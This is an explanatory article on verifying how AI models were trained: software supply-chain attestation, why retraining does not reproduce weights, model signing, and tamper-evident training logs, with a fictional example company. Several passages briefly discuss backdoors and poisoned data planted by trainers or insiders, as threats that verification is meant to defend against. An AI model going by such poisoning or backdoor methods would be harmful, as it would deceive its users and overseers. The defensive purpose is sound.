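# Attesting how a model was trained when training cannot be reproduced

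## How software provenance works and why it falls short for trained models

A file's provenance is the account of the inputs and process that produced it. Someone who downloads a program receives a binary that hardly anyone can read, and may want to know whether it came from the source code its developers publish. The same question arises for machine-learning models. The file is a set of weights, the numbers (billions in a language model) that determine how the model behaves, and the inputs are training data, code and settings. The trainer, the party that runs the training job, makes claims about those inputs. A verifier, such as a user, auditor or regulator, has to decide whether to believe them.

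Software engineers have worked for more than a decade on verifying how a program was built. They can trust the machine that built it, or they can build it again and compare the results. Both approaches are harder to apply to large training runs, because the trainer usually controls the machines, and a second run costs about as much as the first and can still produce different weights.

### The cryptographic tools

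A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, but there is a practical way for SHA-1, an older function. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of an industry specification for supply-chain security, describes an attack in which someone creates a harmless file and a malicious one with the same SHA-1 hash, gets the harmless one through review, and then submits the malicious one.

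To use digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a file, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. It is not evidence that the file's claims are true, which matters a good deal when the signer is the party under suspicion.

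A commitment is a short published value, usually a hash, that ties the publisher to specific data without revealing it. A trainer could publish the hash of a dataset before training, keep the dataset private, and show it to an auditor a year later. The auditor recomputes the hash, and if the trainer has changed even one document, the hashes won't match. But outsiders who can guess the data (a public encyclopedia dump, for example) can confirm their guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the published hash. To prevent this, a careful trainer adds a long random value to the data before hashing and later gives the auditor both.

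A Merkle tree lets one short value commit to many items. The trainer hashes every document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that one document is in the tree, the trainer supplies the document and the neighboring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. The proof needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes for $n$ items. For a billion documents, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-256.

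### in-toto statements and SLSA levels

An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about a particular file. The open-source framework in-toto supplies the most widely used format for software. Its *Statement layer specification* defines four fields: the version of the format; the "subject", which lists the files concerned and their hashes; the "predicate type", which identifies the kind of claim; and the "predicate", which contains the claim. Verifiers match subjects purely by hash, so an attestation still applies if a file is renamed, but not if any bit of it changes. A subject may list hashes from several algorithms, and a match on any one of them counts, so a verifier who accepts SHA-1 alongside SHA-256 gets only the protection of SHA-1.

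SLSA (2023) published an example, with text by in-toto's maintainers, that follows a small program from source to release. Separate statements cover the checkout of the source code, the code review, the tests, the build, and a trace of the files the build opened. The build statement's subject is the SHA-256 hash of the finished binary, and its predicate gives the source repository, the exact revision and the identity of the build service. in-toto also has a "layout", a signed policy in which the project's owners name who may carry out each step and which files may pass between steps. The verifier checks the whole bundle of statements against the layout.

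The format doesn't require a predicate to contain useful information, but SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) does. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* describes in-toto as the neutral layer for expressing information and SLSA as the layer that specifies which information a given level needs. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, released in November 2025, added a track for handling source code (SLSA, 2025). The Build Track, which covers the step from inputs to finished file, is the one relevant to training.

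SLSA models a build platform that many customers share. A customer, or "tenant", requests a build and supplies parameters such as the address of the source code. The platform's operator runs a control plane, which the tenant should not be able to influence. The control plane fetches the inputs, prepares an environment and starts the tenant's build steps inside it. From Level 2 upwards, it also writes and signs the provenance. SLSA's *Build* page defines the levels as follows.

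| Build level | What it requires | What forging the provenance takes |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | No provenance exists, so there is nothing to forge |
| L1 | Provenance that describes how the platform built the file; it may be incomplete and unsigned | Trivial: the forger edits the record or writes a new one |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one |
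| L3 | A hardened platform isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the tenant's build steps | A vulnerability that most adversaries could not exploit |

Level 1 is meant to catch mistakes, such as a release built from a revision that never reached the public repository. At Level 2, a signature reveals any edit made to the record after the build, because the edited record no longer matches it. The signature does not stop a tenant from attacking the build process from inside. SLSA's examples include build steps that break out of their container and reach the signing key, a malicious build that replaces the `make` program on a shared machine so that the next build uses the replacement, and an attacker who puts a tampered component in a cache used by later builds. In each case, the result is a false record signed with a genuine key. Level 3 prevents these attacks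 by running every build in a fresh environment, storing keys separately, and preventing one build from poisoning the cache used by another.

Even at Level 3, an engineer with administrative access can log in to a build machine and alter a build in progress, and the platform will sign the result as usual. SLSA advises verifiers to choose their platforms carefully and to look for controls such as two-person approval and audit logs. The levels also apply to one build at a time, so a Level 3 program may contain Level 0 components. Similarly, a fine-tuned model could earn Level 3 for the fine-tuning even if its base model has no provenance.

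### Trusting the builder or building again

A verifier who relies on the builder keeps a list of build platforms, their public keys and the level to which each one deserves trust. When a file arrives, the verifier checks the signature, checks that the subject's hash matches the file, looks up the platform's level, and compares the recorded parameters, such as the repository, branch and compiler flags, with the expected ones. These checks take little work and are easy to automate, but their reliability depends on the honesty and competence of the platform's operator.

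The alternative is to have other people repeat the build. A build is reproducible if the same inputs give a bit-for-bit identical output. When two or more independent platforms run it and get the same hash, SLSA calls the build "verified reproducible", and an attacker then has to corrupt all of the platforms in the same way. Reproducible builds are no longer unusual for ordinary software. The Reproducible Builds project lists 36,427 packages as successfully reproduced, which is 96.9% of those in the "trixie" release of the Debian operating system for standard 64-bit PCs. One of the project's tools, rebuilderd, issues an in-toto record whenever a rebuild matches. In May 2026, according to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), the distribution began to block new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. A follow-up message, *Re: bits from the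 release team* (2026), allows for exceptions and expresses hope that their number will fall.

Despite that record, SLSA treats verified reproducible builds as only one way to meet its requirements, even at its top level, and it gives four reasons. Rebuilding does not protect against malicious source code, bad dependencies or tampering during distribution. The rebuilders must be independent, because if they all run the same vulnerable pipeline software, one exploit compromises them all. Some builds are hard to make reproducible. And a company with closed source code would have to either show it to several outside rebuilders, which many would refuse to do, or pay for several independent rebuilders in-house. The first draft of SLSA listed reproducible builds under its old Level 4, but in version 1.2 they are only a candidate for a future Level 4.

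This position is reasonable for the case SLSA is designed for, in which a developer builds on a large shared service whose operator has no particular stake in the program. The operator's signature then provides evidence beyond the developer's own claim. It provides much less if the developer and the operator are the same company.

### Training as a build

In 2023 Google proposed applying the same methods to machine learning. It argued that training is a build, since it transforms input data into output data, and that a dataset is a dependency like any software library. By this reasoning, SLSA would need no special extension for models, though Google conceded that the specification needed more work on how to describe datasets and pretrained models. How far the analogy holds depends on what happens in a training run.

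A run begins with initial weights, usually random numbers, or the weights of an earlier model if the trainer is refining one. The trainer divides the data into batches. For a language model a batch is a set of text passages cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one training step, the computer runs the current model on one batch, measures how badly it predicted the text (the loss), and calculates for every weight how a small change would affect that loss (the gradient). It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The rule that turns gradients into shifts, the optimizer, generally has a state of its own. The popular Adam optimizer, for example, stores two running averages for each weight. Writing $w_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps, $s_t$ for the optimizer's state and $B_t$ for the next batch, one step is

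$$(w_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = U(w_t, s_t, B_t),$$

where $U$ stands for the training code and its settings. The output of each step is the input of the next, and a large run repeats this many thousands of times.

The trainer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's state, so that a crash does not mean starting over. Most trainers do not publish their checkpoints. An exception is Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) released its full pretraining dataset and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

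One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so trainers spread each step over many GPUs, processors that carry out thousands of calculations in parallel. In the most common arrangement, each GPU or group of GPUs computes a gradient for its share of the batch, and the cluster adds these gradients together before updating the weights. Much of the computation in a training run is addition, both within each chip and between chips.

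Trusting the builder's word is the easier of the two approaches to apply to model training, but it falls short when the trainer runs the build platform. For training that needs no GPUs or comparable accelerators, Google recommended using an existing SLSA-enabled service such as GitHub Actions. Large models do need accelerators, and their trainers typically run the job on clusters that they own or administer. Such a trainer both uses and administers the platform, and also holds the signing key. SLSA Level 3 does not cover platform administrators, so it does not cover the party whose claim needs checking.

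Even with a neutral operator, the Level 3 rules have gaps that matter more for models than for programs. SLSA requires the platform to list all of the tenant's parameters, but requires only a "best effort" at a complete list of dependencies. If the training data is a dependency, as Google argued, the provenance may omit some of what a verifier of models most wants to check. The isolation rule also permits a build to call a remote service outside the trusted platform. If GitHub Actions launched a job that ran on a private cluster, the provenance would accurately record only the launch. A build script may also download a finished file and save it as its output. For a program, a reviewer of the script would probably notice. If the file contained model weights, the platform would issue a genuine record of a "training job" in which no training took place, and a verifier would have to read the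 script and know what it downloads to detect this.

### Why running it again does not settle the question

For a verifier to rebuild a model, the trainer has to hand over everything that affected the result. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the training code, the dataset, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software down to compiler versions, and the hardware down to the model of GPU and the wiring between GPUs. Arithmetic is a bigger problem than random numbers and software versions, which also complicate rebuilding ordinary software to some degree.

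Computers store most numbers in training in floating point, a format with a limited number of significant digits, and they round after each operation. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, has eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 that leaves room only for even numbers: 256, 258, 260 and so on. Now add 1 to 256. The exact answer, 257, lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is zero, which is 256. Add 1 again and the answer is 256 again. If one adds the two ones first, however, they make 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which fits exactly. With $\oplus$ for addition followed by rounding,

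$$(256 \oplus 1) \oplus 1 = 256, \qquad 256 \oplus (1 \oplus 1) = 258.$$

Addition in floating point is not associative: the grouping changes the answer.

Real hardware is more precise than this example. The matrix units on current GPUs take BF16 inputs but accumulate the products in a 32-bit format, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains. A number in that format has 24 significant binary digits, so the same failure still occurs, but at 16,777,216 instead of 256. In ordinary sums, the last digits still depend on the order of addition. A GPU splits a long sum into pieces, and the software chooses how. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how the standard libraries pick among many small programs, called kernels, according to the type of GPU and the shape of the data, so two types of GPU may well run different kernels. Their matrix units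 also round differently from one hardware generation to the next, in ways that are not officially documented.

Computation on one fixed machine is more reproducible than its reputation suggests. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) studied inference, the running of finished models, and found that the software and the input shapes normally fix the order of addition. The only source of true run-to-run variation in its experiments was a type of kernel that adds partial results in whatever order they finish. A verifier with the same hardware, the same software and enough time could in principle get the same bits, and engineers have since made individual training steps repeat exactly across different hardware. But developers don't take such precautions in ordinary training runs.

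A difference in the last digit would hardly matter if it stayed there. It does not, because each step starts from the result of the one before. For the simplest optimizer, which subtracts the gradient times a small number $\eta$, a tiny gap $\delta_t$ between two otherwise identical runs develops roughly as

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, its curvature. Where the loss curves upward gently, the gap shrinks. Where it curves downward, or upward too sharply for the step size, the gap grows with every step, and rounding keeps supplying new gaps. Growth of only 1% a step turns a difference of one part in ten million into a difference of order one after about 1,600 steps.

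Experiments bear this out, but the effect depends on when the change is made. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) trained pairs of identical networks and nudged the weights of one by $10^{-7}$ at a chosen moment. After an early nudge, a substantial "loss barrier" could separate the two networks' later weights, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line between them, a sign that they have settled in different valleys. A late nudge had far less effect. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) also found that even extremely small early perturbations reliably made runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fell quickly as training went on. It matched up the two networks' neurons before measuring the distance between them, to check whether they were the same network with its neurons in a different order. *Reproducible by Seed?*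 (2026) reports an earlier result by Summers and Dinneen, who got vastly different final models by changing one bit in the initial weights.

Donaghy and colleagues expect someone who follows a published recipe exactly to end up with "slightly different model weights", which sounds like a smaller difference than the perturbation experiments found. Both can be right if "slightly" describes behavior, since two honest runs may score about equally well on tests while their weights are far apart. Even a slight difference in weights rules out verification by comparing hashes, because changing one bit changes the whole hash. A verifier could instead accept weights that are close, but would need a tolerance that admits honest runs and excludes dishonest ones, and it is hard to see where to set it. Donaghy and colleagues point out that planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a chosen input,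 takes only a few data points. The resulting change in weights may well be smaller than the gap between two honest runs.

A full rebuild is also expensive, because it needs roughly as much computing as the original run. A verifier who pays for one gets a single comparison and, if the weights differ, learns almost nothing about why. Debian's volunteers, by contrast, can rebuild a package overnight and try again when something looks odd. Hatta, who argues for reproducible builds for AI, accepts that most actors can't realistically be expected to fully reproduce a trillion-parameter model at 2026 prices. Even for the far smaller Open-1B, replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, and its creators divide the checking of individual steps among many volunteers.

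A verifier also could not buy the training data, because many trainers treat it as a trade secret and some could not share it even if they wanted to. Hatta notes that a corpus may contain personal information or copyrighted works, or that the trainer may have collected it under a legal exception that allows text mining but not redistribution. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, accommodates these limits in its definition of open-source AI, which asks for enough information about the data to let a skilled person build a "substantially equivalent" system. That may suit someone who wants to build on the model, but it gives a verifier nothing to compare, because training on equivalent data does not produce identical weights.

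### A declared recipe that is not the real one

The remaining threat is that a trainer publishes weights with a recipe (the data, code, settings and starting point) that isn't the one that produced them. The trainer may have omitted a dataset it had no right to use, or trained on questions from the tests customers use to compare models. It may have claimed to start from random weights when it started from a competitor's, or added examples that plant a bias or a backdoor. Signing the finished weights helps against tampering on the way to the user, but not against this threat, because the trainer can sign them whatever recipe it used.

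Software has the same problem in principle. SLSA states that its controls cannot directly mitigate the risk from a producer who intends to harm its own users, and it advises consumers to find other reasons for trust, such as many people reading the source code or a company having a lot to lose in court. The first reason is weaker for models, because weights have no source that people can read line by line, only a training recipe, which is itself in doubt. Google compared inspecting a model for injected behavior to reverse-engineering an executable to look for malware, and considered such inspection insufficient.

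An insider with access to the data pipeline or the cluster can swap a few batches, or edit a checkpoint between two steps, without anyone else knowing. The company then unknowingly signs a false statement about how the model was trained. This is in some ways easier to defend against than a dishonest company, because an honest company wants to catch the culprit and can restrict access, require two people to approve changes and keep logs that the insider cannot rewrite. A dishonest company can switch off those controls, or run the real job on a different cluster and show outsiders complete records of a decoy run.

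## Deciding what to claim, and what the trainer's own signature supports

"We trained this model on licensed text" can mean that the run included licensed text, or that it used only licensed text. The two claims need very different evidence, so a trainer should decide which claim it is making before collecting evidence. Verifiers mostly ask about six things. In the table, $w_0$ stands for the initial weights, $B_t$ for the batch at step $t$, $U$ for the training code with its settings, $w_T$ for the released weights and $D$ for the declared dataset.

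| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| These weights came from this trainer | The trainer released the file with this hash |
| The run used this data | Every document in $D$ appeared in at least one batch |
| The run used no other data | Every batch contained only documents from $D$, and $w_0$ had not learned from anything else |
| The run followed this code and these settings | Every step from $w_0$ to $w_T$ applied the declared $U$ |
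| The run took this much compute | The arithmetic operations in all the steps add up to the declared total |
| Training began from these weights | The first step started from the declared $w_0$ |

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) coined the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol by which a trainer convinces a verifier of the data that produced a set of weights. The paper includes the amount of compute among the things such a protocol could verify. A compute claim can state a minimum or a maximum. A buyer may want to know that a model got at least the training the buyer paid for, while a regulator with a compute threshold wants to know that the model's training did not exceed it. A maximum is harder to show, because the trainer may have left a whole stage of training out of its account.

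### Why "no other data" is harder than "this data"

To show that a document went into the run, the trainer needs to account for the step that used it and to connect that step to the released weights. Undeclared steps elsewhere would not make the claim false. The claim that the run used no other data has no such tolerance. It requires

$$(w_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = U(w_t, s_t, B_t) \quad\text{and}\quad B_t \subseteq D \quad\text{for every } t = 0, \dots, T-1,$$

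where $s_t$ is the optimizer's state, and the verifier must also know what $w_0$ is. If a run has 500,000 steps, a perfect account of 499,999 of them isn't enough. The gap could even hide more than one step, since nothing limits how much training took place between the last recorded weights before it and the first ones after it.

A trainer can hide training that took place before the recorded run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, considers a developer who trains first on a privately scraped dataset and then on the trust's data. The developer could give an entirely accurate record of the second phase and omit the first. To catch this, the trust would ask for the chain of checkpoints from initialization to final model, and would also have to check that the initial weights did not come from private training. If the initial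 weights are random and the trainer discloses the code and the seed (the number that starts the random number generator), a verifier can regenerate them. If they come from an earlier model, the same question arises about that model's training.

Tests on the finished model can't establish that the trainer declared all the data. Language models temporarily overfit to text they have just seen, and some verification methods look for that effect to confirm that declared data was used. But Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a run can show all the expected traces and still include poisoned data that the trainer never declared. Their system records every update in a signed chain and replays a random sample of the updates. On a model with 2.02 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. A complete record of training therefore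 need not add prohibitive overhead, although the fast version of the system assumes that the trainer cannot forge or extract the obfuscated program that signs the records.

A trainer may prefer a narrower denial, such as "we did not train on this book". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying such a denial as a separate problem from showing what a model did train on. Verifying the denial requires the same complete record, plus a way to search it. Ordinary hashes find only exact copies. Liu and Sharma add a second kind of hash that lets a verifier look for fragments of a text, but it would still miss a paraphrase.

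### What model signing covers

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of model-signing, a library and command-line tool. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool is meant for public model hubs, which give users no way to tell whether an uploaded model matches what came out of training or to trace it to its creator. The tool hashes every file in a model's directory, puts the list of hashes into an in-toto statement and signs it. A user then runs the tool to check the signature, hash the downloaded files and compare those hashes with the signed list.

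By default, signing uses Sigstore, open-source services that let developers sign without managing long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate in that account's name. Sigstore records each signing in a transparency log, a public append-only record in which anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry. A company that monitors the log can notice if somebody else signs in its name. In an experiment with the model hub Kaggle, OpenSSF found that signatures let users distinguish a model uploaded by Meta from one uploaded by a spoofed account.

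All of this supports the first claim in the table and none of the other five. The statement could hold more information, but Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) leaves even model-card information to future versions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists training data sources and hardware as metadata to be added later. Google, which developed model-signing with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, said the tool's protection depends on the training infrastructure being "trustworthy and not compromised".

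The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, goes further and gives guidance on signing claims about how a model was made. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes integrity claims (the model has this hash), provenance claims (this process produced it from these inputs) and generic property claims, such as a test score. Every claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The user first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature, and trusts A less if a claim turns out to be false. CoSAI also advises producers to sign at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between.

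This is a sensible way to organize claims, but it relies on false ones being discovered. A user can discover a false test score by running the test, but a false list of training data may never be discovered, which would leave A's reputation intact. The guidance also doesn't set out what evidence A should have before signing, and the signature doesn't supply any. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) discusses the compressed copies of models that most people run on their own machines, and notes that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored copy "just as validly".

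### An example statement

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of training claim to record and bind to a model's hash: data lineage, code lineage, dependencies and environment, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), compute context, and run metadata. The statement below covers these six and adds the initial weights, the amount of compute and the completeness of the data, which are not on the paper's list and are marked with an asterisk. It describes Heron-7B, a fictional 7-billion-weight model from a fictional company, Larkfield, and uses the fields that SLSA defines for build provenance. "Stranger" means someone with the weights, the statement and Larkfield's public key, but no access to Larkfield.

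| Field | Value for Heron-7B | Can a stranger check it? |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | in-toto Statement, version 1 | Yes |
| `subject` | `heron-7b.safetensors`, SHA-256 `4be1…9c07` | Yes, by hashing the download |
| `predicateType` | SLSA build provenance, version 1 | Yes, but it only identifies the format |
| `buildType` | "Larkfield pretraining v3", a document that explains the fields below | Can read the document, but not tell whether the run followed it |
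| `externalParameters`: hyperparameters | AdamW optimizer; peak learning rate 0.0003; 4 million tokens per batch; 500,000 steps; hash of the random seed | No |
| `resolvedDependencies`: data | Merkle root of 1.8 billion documents (2 trillion tokens); sampling policy | If the dataset is public, can check that it matches the root, but not that the run used it |
| `resolvedDependencies`: code | Git commit `7d03…e1` | If the repository is public, can read the code, but not tell whether it ran |
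| `resolvedDependencies`: environment | Hashes of the container image and the list of library versions | As for code |
| `resolvedDependencies`: initial weights* | Hash of the random initial weights | With the code and seed, can regenerate them, but not tell whether training began there |
| `internalParameters`: compute context | 256 NVIDIA H100 GPUs; hash of the driver versions | No |
| `builder.id` | "Larkfield cluster 2" | Can check that Larkfield signed, but not that the job ran there |
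| `metadata` | Started 3 August 2026, finished 13 August 2026 | No |
| `byproducts` | Hash of the training log | If Larkfield later discloses a log, can check that it is the same one |
| `larkfield_operations`* | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | Only that it fits the other numbers |
| `larkfield_dataComplete`* | true | No |

Some of the numbers constrain one another. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, and $6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^{12})$ is indeed $8.4 \times 10^{22}$. Spread over 256 GPUs and ten days, that is about 380 trillion operations per second for each GPU, a believable rate for an H100. These checks might catch a careless forger, but not one who did the same arithmetic first.

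The seed and driver versions are easy to guess, so hashing them keeps them private only if Larkfield first adds a long random value to each.

The last field, `larkfield_dataComplete`, deserves the most attention. SLSA calls only for a best effort at listing dependencies, so a statement that names one dataset doesn't rule out others. Without this field, if somebody later found a second dataset, Larkfield could reply that it had never denied using one. But SLSA verifiers are supposed to ignore fields they don't recognize, so standard software would skip this one. A buyer who wants this check has to agree on the field with the trainer beforehand and write a rule for it. Even then, the field contains only Larkfield's own assertion. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard that lapsed in October 2026, has the same weakness. Its sample statement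 about training data includes the entry `"all_licensed": true`. The Merkle root next to that entry can fix which documents the trainer means, but it can't show who had the right to use them.

The stranger could try to test the data claim on the model itself with a membership inference attack, a statistical test that guesses whether a model trained on a given text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a positive result is not sound proof, because finding out how often the test gives a false alarm would require training versions of the model without the text, which nobody can afford. They do accept some other evidence, such as evidence from specially planted texts.

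Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed provenance is reliable either. They propose a gate to a company's systems that checks signatures, scans the files for malicious code and quarantines any model whose evidence is insufficient.

### SLSA levels on the trainer's own cluster

Larkfield could reach Build Level 1 today by having its training script write the statement. Level 2 requires a hosted platform that signs the statement. SLSA counts dedicated infrastructure as hosted if it isn't an individual's workstation, so Larkfield's cluster qualifies as hosted. SLSA also allows one organization to fill several roles, and in one of its examples a small team certifies its own build platform. Larkfield may therefore be both producer and platform operator, and assess itself.

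Level 3 would take substantial engineering, because the platform must not let anyone influence a running build from outside unless the provenance records it. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in the Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, explain why training is a poor fit for this requirement. Training often proceeds by improvised steps that no central configuration records, and because runs are expensive, many training libraries let engineers "sideload" new data or code into a running job. A Level 3 platform for training would have to log every such intervention as a parameter or forbid it. The white paper calls the higher levels particularly challenging for models. When it appeared, Google was adopting signed provenance that ties each model to the service account (an account for a program, not a person) that trained it, to stop an insider from overwriting a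 model unnoticed.

That aim is worth pursuing, and the signature is good evidence for Google's own security staff, who are checking on colleagues who don't hold the key. An outsider who is checking on Google itself can use the signature to confirm who made the statement, but not whether it is true. A self-certified Level 3 adds only the company's own claim about its platform.

Launching the job from a neutral service doesn't help much, because if Larkfield's cluster supplies facts for the provenance, SLSA's rule for self-hosted machines applies the level's requirements to the cluster too. SLSA's suggestions for buying from a closed vendor are more useful here: asking for credible evidence, writing the requirement into the contract, or insisting on certification by an outside auditor. Certification brings in a second party, but it covers the platform as the auditor found it, not each run that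 follows.

### A hosted service that signs for its customer

Suppose a small company, Pell, fine-tunes Heron-7B through a commercial service. Pell uploads a file of examples and picks the base model and a few settings. The service runs its own training code on its own machines and returns the new weights with a signed statement. In this case the tenant (Pell) and the platform (the service) are actually separate, as in SLSA's model, and Pell has no access to the signing key.

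The service can also know most of what it signs, because it received the file, chose the code, loaded the base model and billed for the compute. If customers can supply only data and settings, it can also vouch that no other data entered this stage of training, which Larkfield's signature could not establish for pretraining. The statement stops applying if Pell trains the weights further after downloading them.

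Much of this advantage disappears if customers can run their own code, which might download finished weights or extra data. The service also can't tell where Pell got its examples, and it has no inside knowledge of how Larkfield trained the base model. Its staff could still collude with Pell, though a service with thousands of customers would risk a lot by colluding with one of them, unless that customer is its parent company.

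Sigstore accepts the identities of automated jobs on GitHub Actions, GitLab, Buildkite and Google Cloud, so a service can sign without a person's key. A verifier has to check whose identity was used. If Pell rents GPUs in its own Google Cloud project and signs with a service account from that project, the statement comes from Pell, although Google owns the machines. Under SLSA's guidance, verifiers should accept only specific pairs of signer and builder, for similar reasons.

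### The case for a bare signature

A trainer's signature has some value even when no one else vouches for the statement. A company can edit a web page about its training data, or later say that the page described another version of the model. A signed statement identifies the model by its exact bytes, and an entry in a public log shows that the statement existed by a certain date. If the statement includes a Merkle root of the dataset, the company can't add a missing document to the list after a court asks for it.

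That makes a lie riskier. Suppose hiding a dataset would save Larkfield \$10 million, and exposure would cost it \$200 million in damages, fines and lost contracts. On average, lying then loses money if the chance of exposure is above 5%. A large training run involves many people, any of whom might talk. If 30 employees know about the hidden dataset and each has a 2% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. The real figure could be much lower, since employees of a company that punishes whistleblowers are likely to stay silent together. Still, exposure by employees works best against the claim that is hardest to prove, "no other data". An employee with convincing evidence of one undeclared dataset can refute that claim, but only if the company has signed those words and not something vaguer.

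SLSA relies on the same reasoning at Level 2, which is meant to deter people who face legal or financial risk, even where the attack itself would be easy. CoSAI tells producers that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". This is an odd claim, because although a true statement may well help a company's defense, a false one gives the other side strong evidence against it.

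Signing a model is easy. Sigstore measured 2.1 seconds to sign Falcon-7B, a 14-gigabyte model about the size of Heron-7B, and 1.8 seconds to verify it. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI. Keeping records good enough that a company's lawyers will let it sign a detailed statement is harder. A lab that improvises its training may not know for certain what went into its own model.

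Penalties work only on a signer with something to lose. Sigstore ties a signature to an account, which may not identify a particular person, and SLSA deliberately accepts pseudonyms. A new account with no assets or reputation behind it can sign anything. Penalties also do little to stop a trainer from signing a false statement in good faith when an insider has tampered with the run.

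## Committing to the inputs and keeping a tamper-evident log of the run

A trainer that writes its whole account after the run can adapt the account to whatever questions come up. If the trainer instead publishes commitments to its inputs before the run and logs every step as it happens, it can only lie later in ways that agree with records other people already hold. The trainer can do this without revealing its data or weights.

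### Before the run

The trainer starts by committing to everything that determines the result. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol in which a committee checks a training provider's work, lists the initial model, the dataset, the training policy (optimizer, loss function, batch size, preprocessing, stopping rule) and the details needed to repeat a step, such as random seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision. These fix the batch at every step, so a trainer that later swaps a batch contradicts the commitment. The trainer keeps large items and publishes only their Merkle roots.

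The training code needs a length limit as well as a hash, because a "training script" could contain a compressed dataset or a set of finished weights and the commitment to it would still be valid. Liu and Sharma therefore cap the code's length, so that in practice the information used in training has to come from the declared data.

The trainer decides what goes into each leaf of the dataset's Merkle tree. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), on tampering in audio datasets, hashes each sample's identifier, label and files together, so flipping a single label changes the root. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if it differs from the published root. This catches an insider who edits the data after its approval. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg et al., 2025) also commits to the preprocessing and the license of each source, so a trainer can't later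 change its account of the licenses.

Suppose a publisher asks Larkfield, the fictional company from the example statement, to prove that an article was in its dataset of a billion documents. Larkfield sends the article's position in the tree, the random value it added before hashing, and the membership proof of 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. If the root the publisher computes from these matches the one Larkfield published before the run, the article was in the committed dataset, though this does not show that the run used it.

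A trainer that picks its own random seed can try thousands of seeds and keep one whose initial weights or data order suit it. To prevent this, the trainer can commit to a secret value, then combine it with a number published later by a public randomness beacon, a service that releases random numbers at fixed times. The trainer can't choose the seed because it can't predict the beacon's number when it commits, and outsiders can't compute the seed until the trainer reveals the secret value.

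### One entry for each step

During the run, the training program writes an entry for every step. A workable entry might look like this:

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Step number, time and type of event | 24 |
| Commitment to the batch | 32 |
| Hash of the state before the step | 32 |
| Hash of the state after the step | 32 |
| Hash of the code and settings in force | 32 |
| Hash of the previous entry | 32 |
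| Signature | 64 |
| Total | 248 |

The "state" includes the weights and the states of the optimizer and random number generators. The state after one step has to match the state before the next. If it doesn't, something changed the model between the two entries.

Large runs crash, and the log has to record each crash. If a run fails at step 40,730 and resumes from the checkpoint saved at step 40,000, the trainer keeps the 730 abandoned entries and adds a restart entry that names the checkpoint. Steps 40,001 to 40,730 then appear twice. The log also has to show when an engineer rolls the run back to skip a bad batch or loads new data into a running job. If the trainer deletes abandoned entries, even just to tidy up the log, it also deletes the evidence that nothing else happened during those steps.

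Because each entry contains the hash of the one before, the entries form a chain. Writing $e_t$ for the rest of entry $t$ and $\|$ for joining two strings,

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, e_t),$$

and editing any entry changes every later hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes how an auditor checks a training ledger of this kind. The auditor recomputes the dataset commitment, recomputes the chain from start to finish, compares the first and last states with the declared initial weights and the released model, and checks that the recorded test scores agree with the other entries. The paper is clear that these checks concern the integrity of the record and don't verify that the trainer carried out the training correctly.

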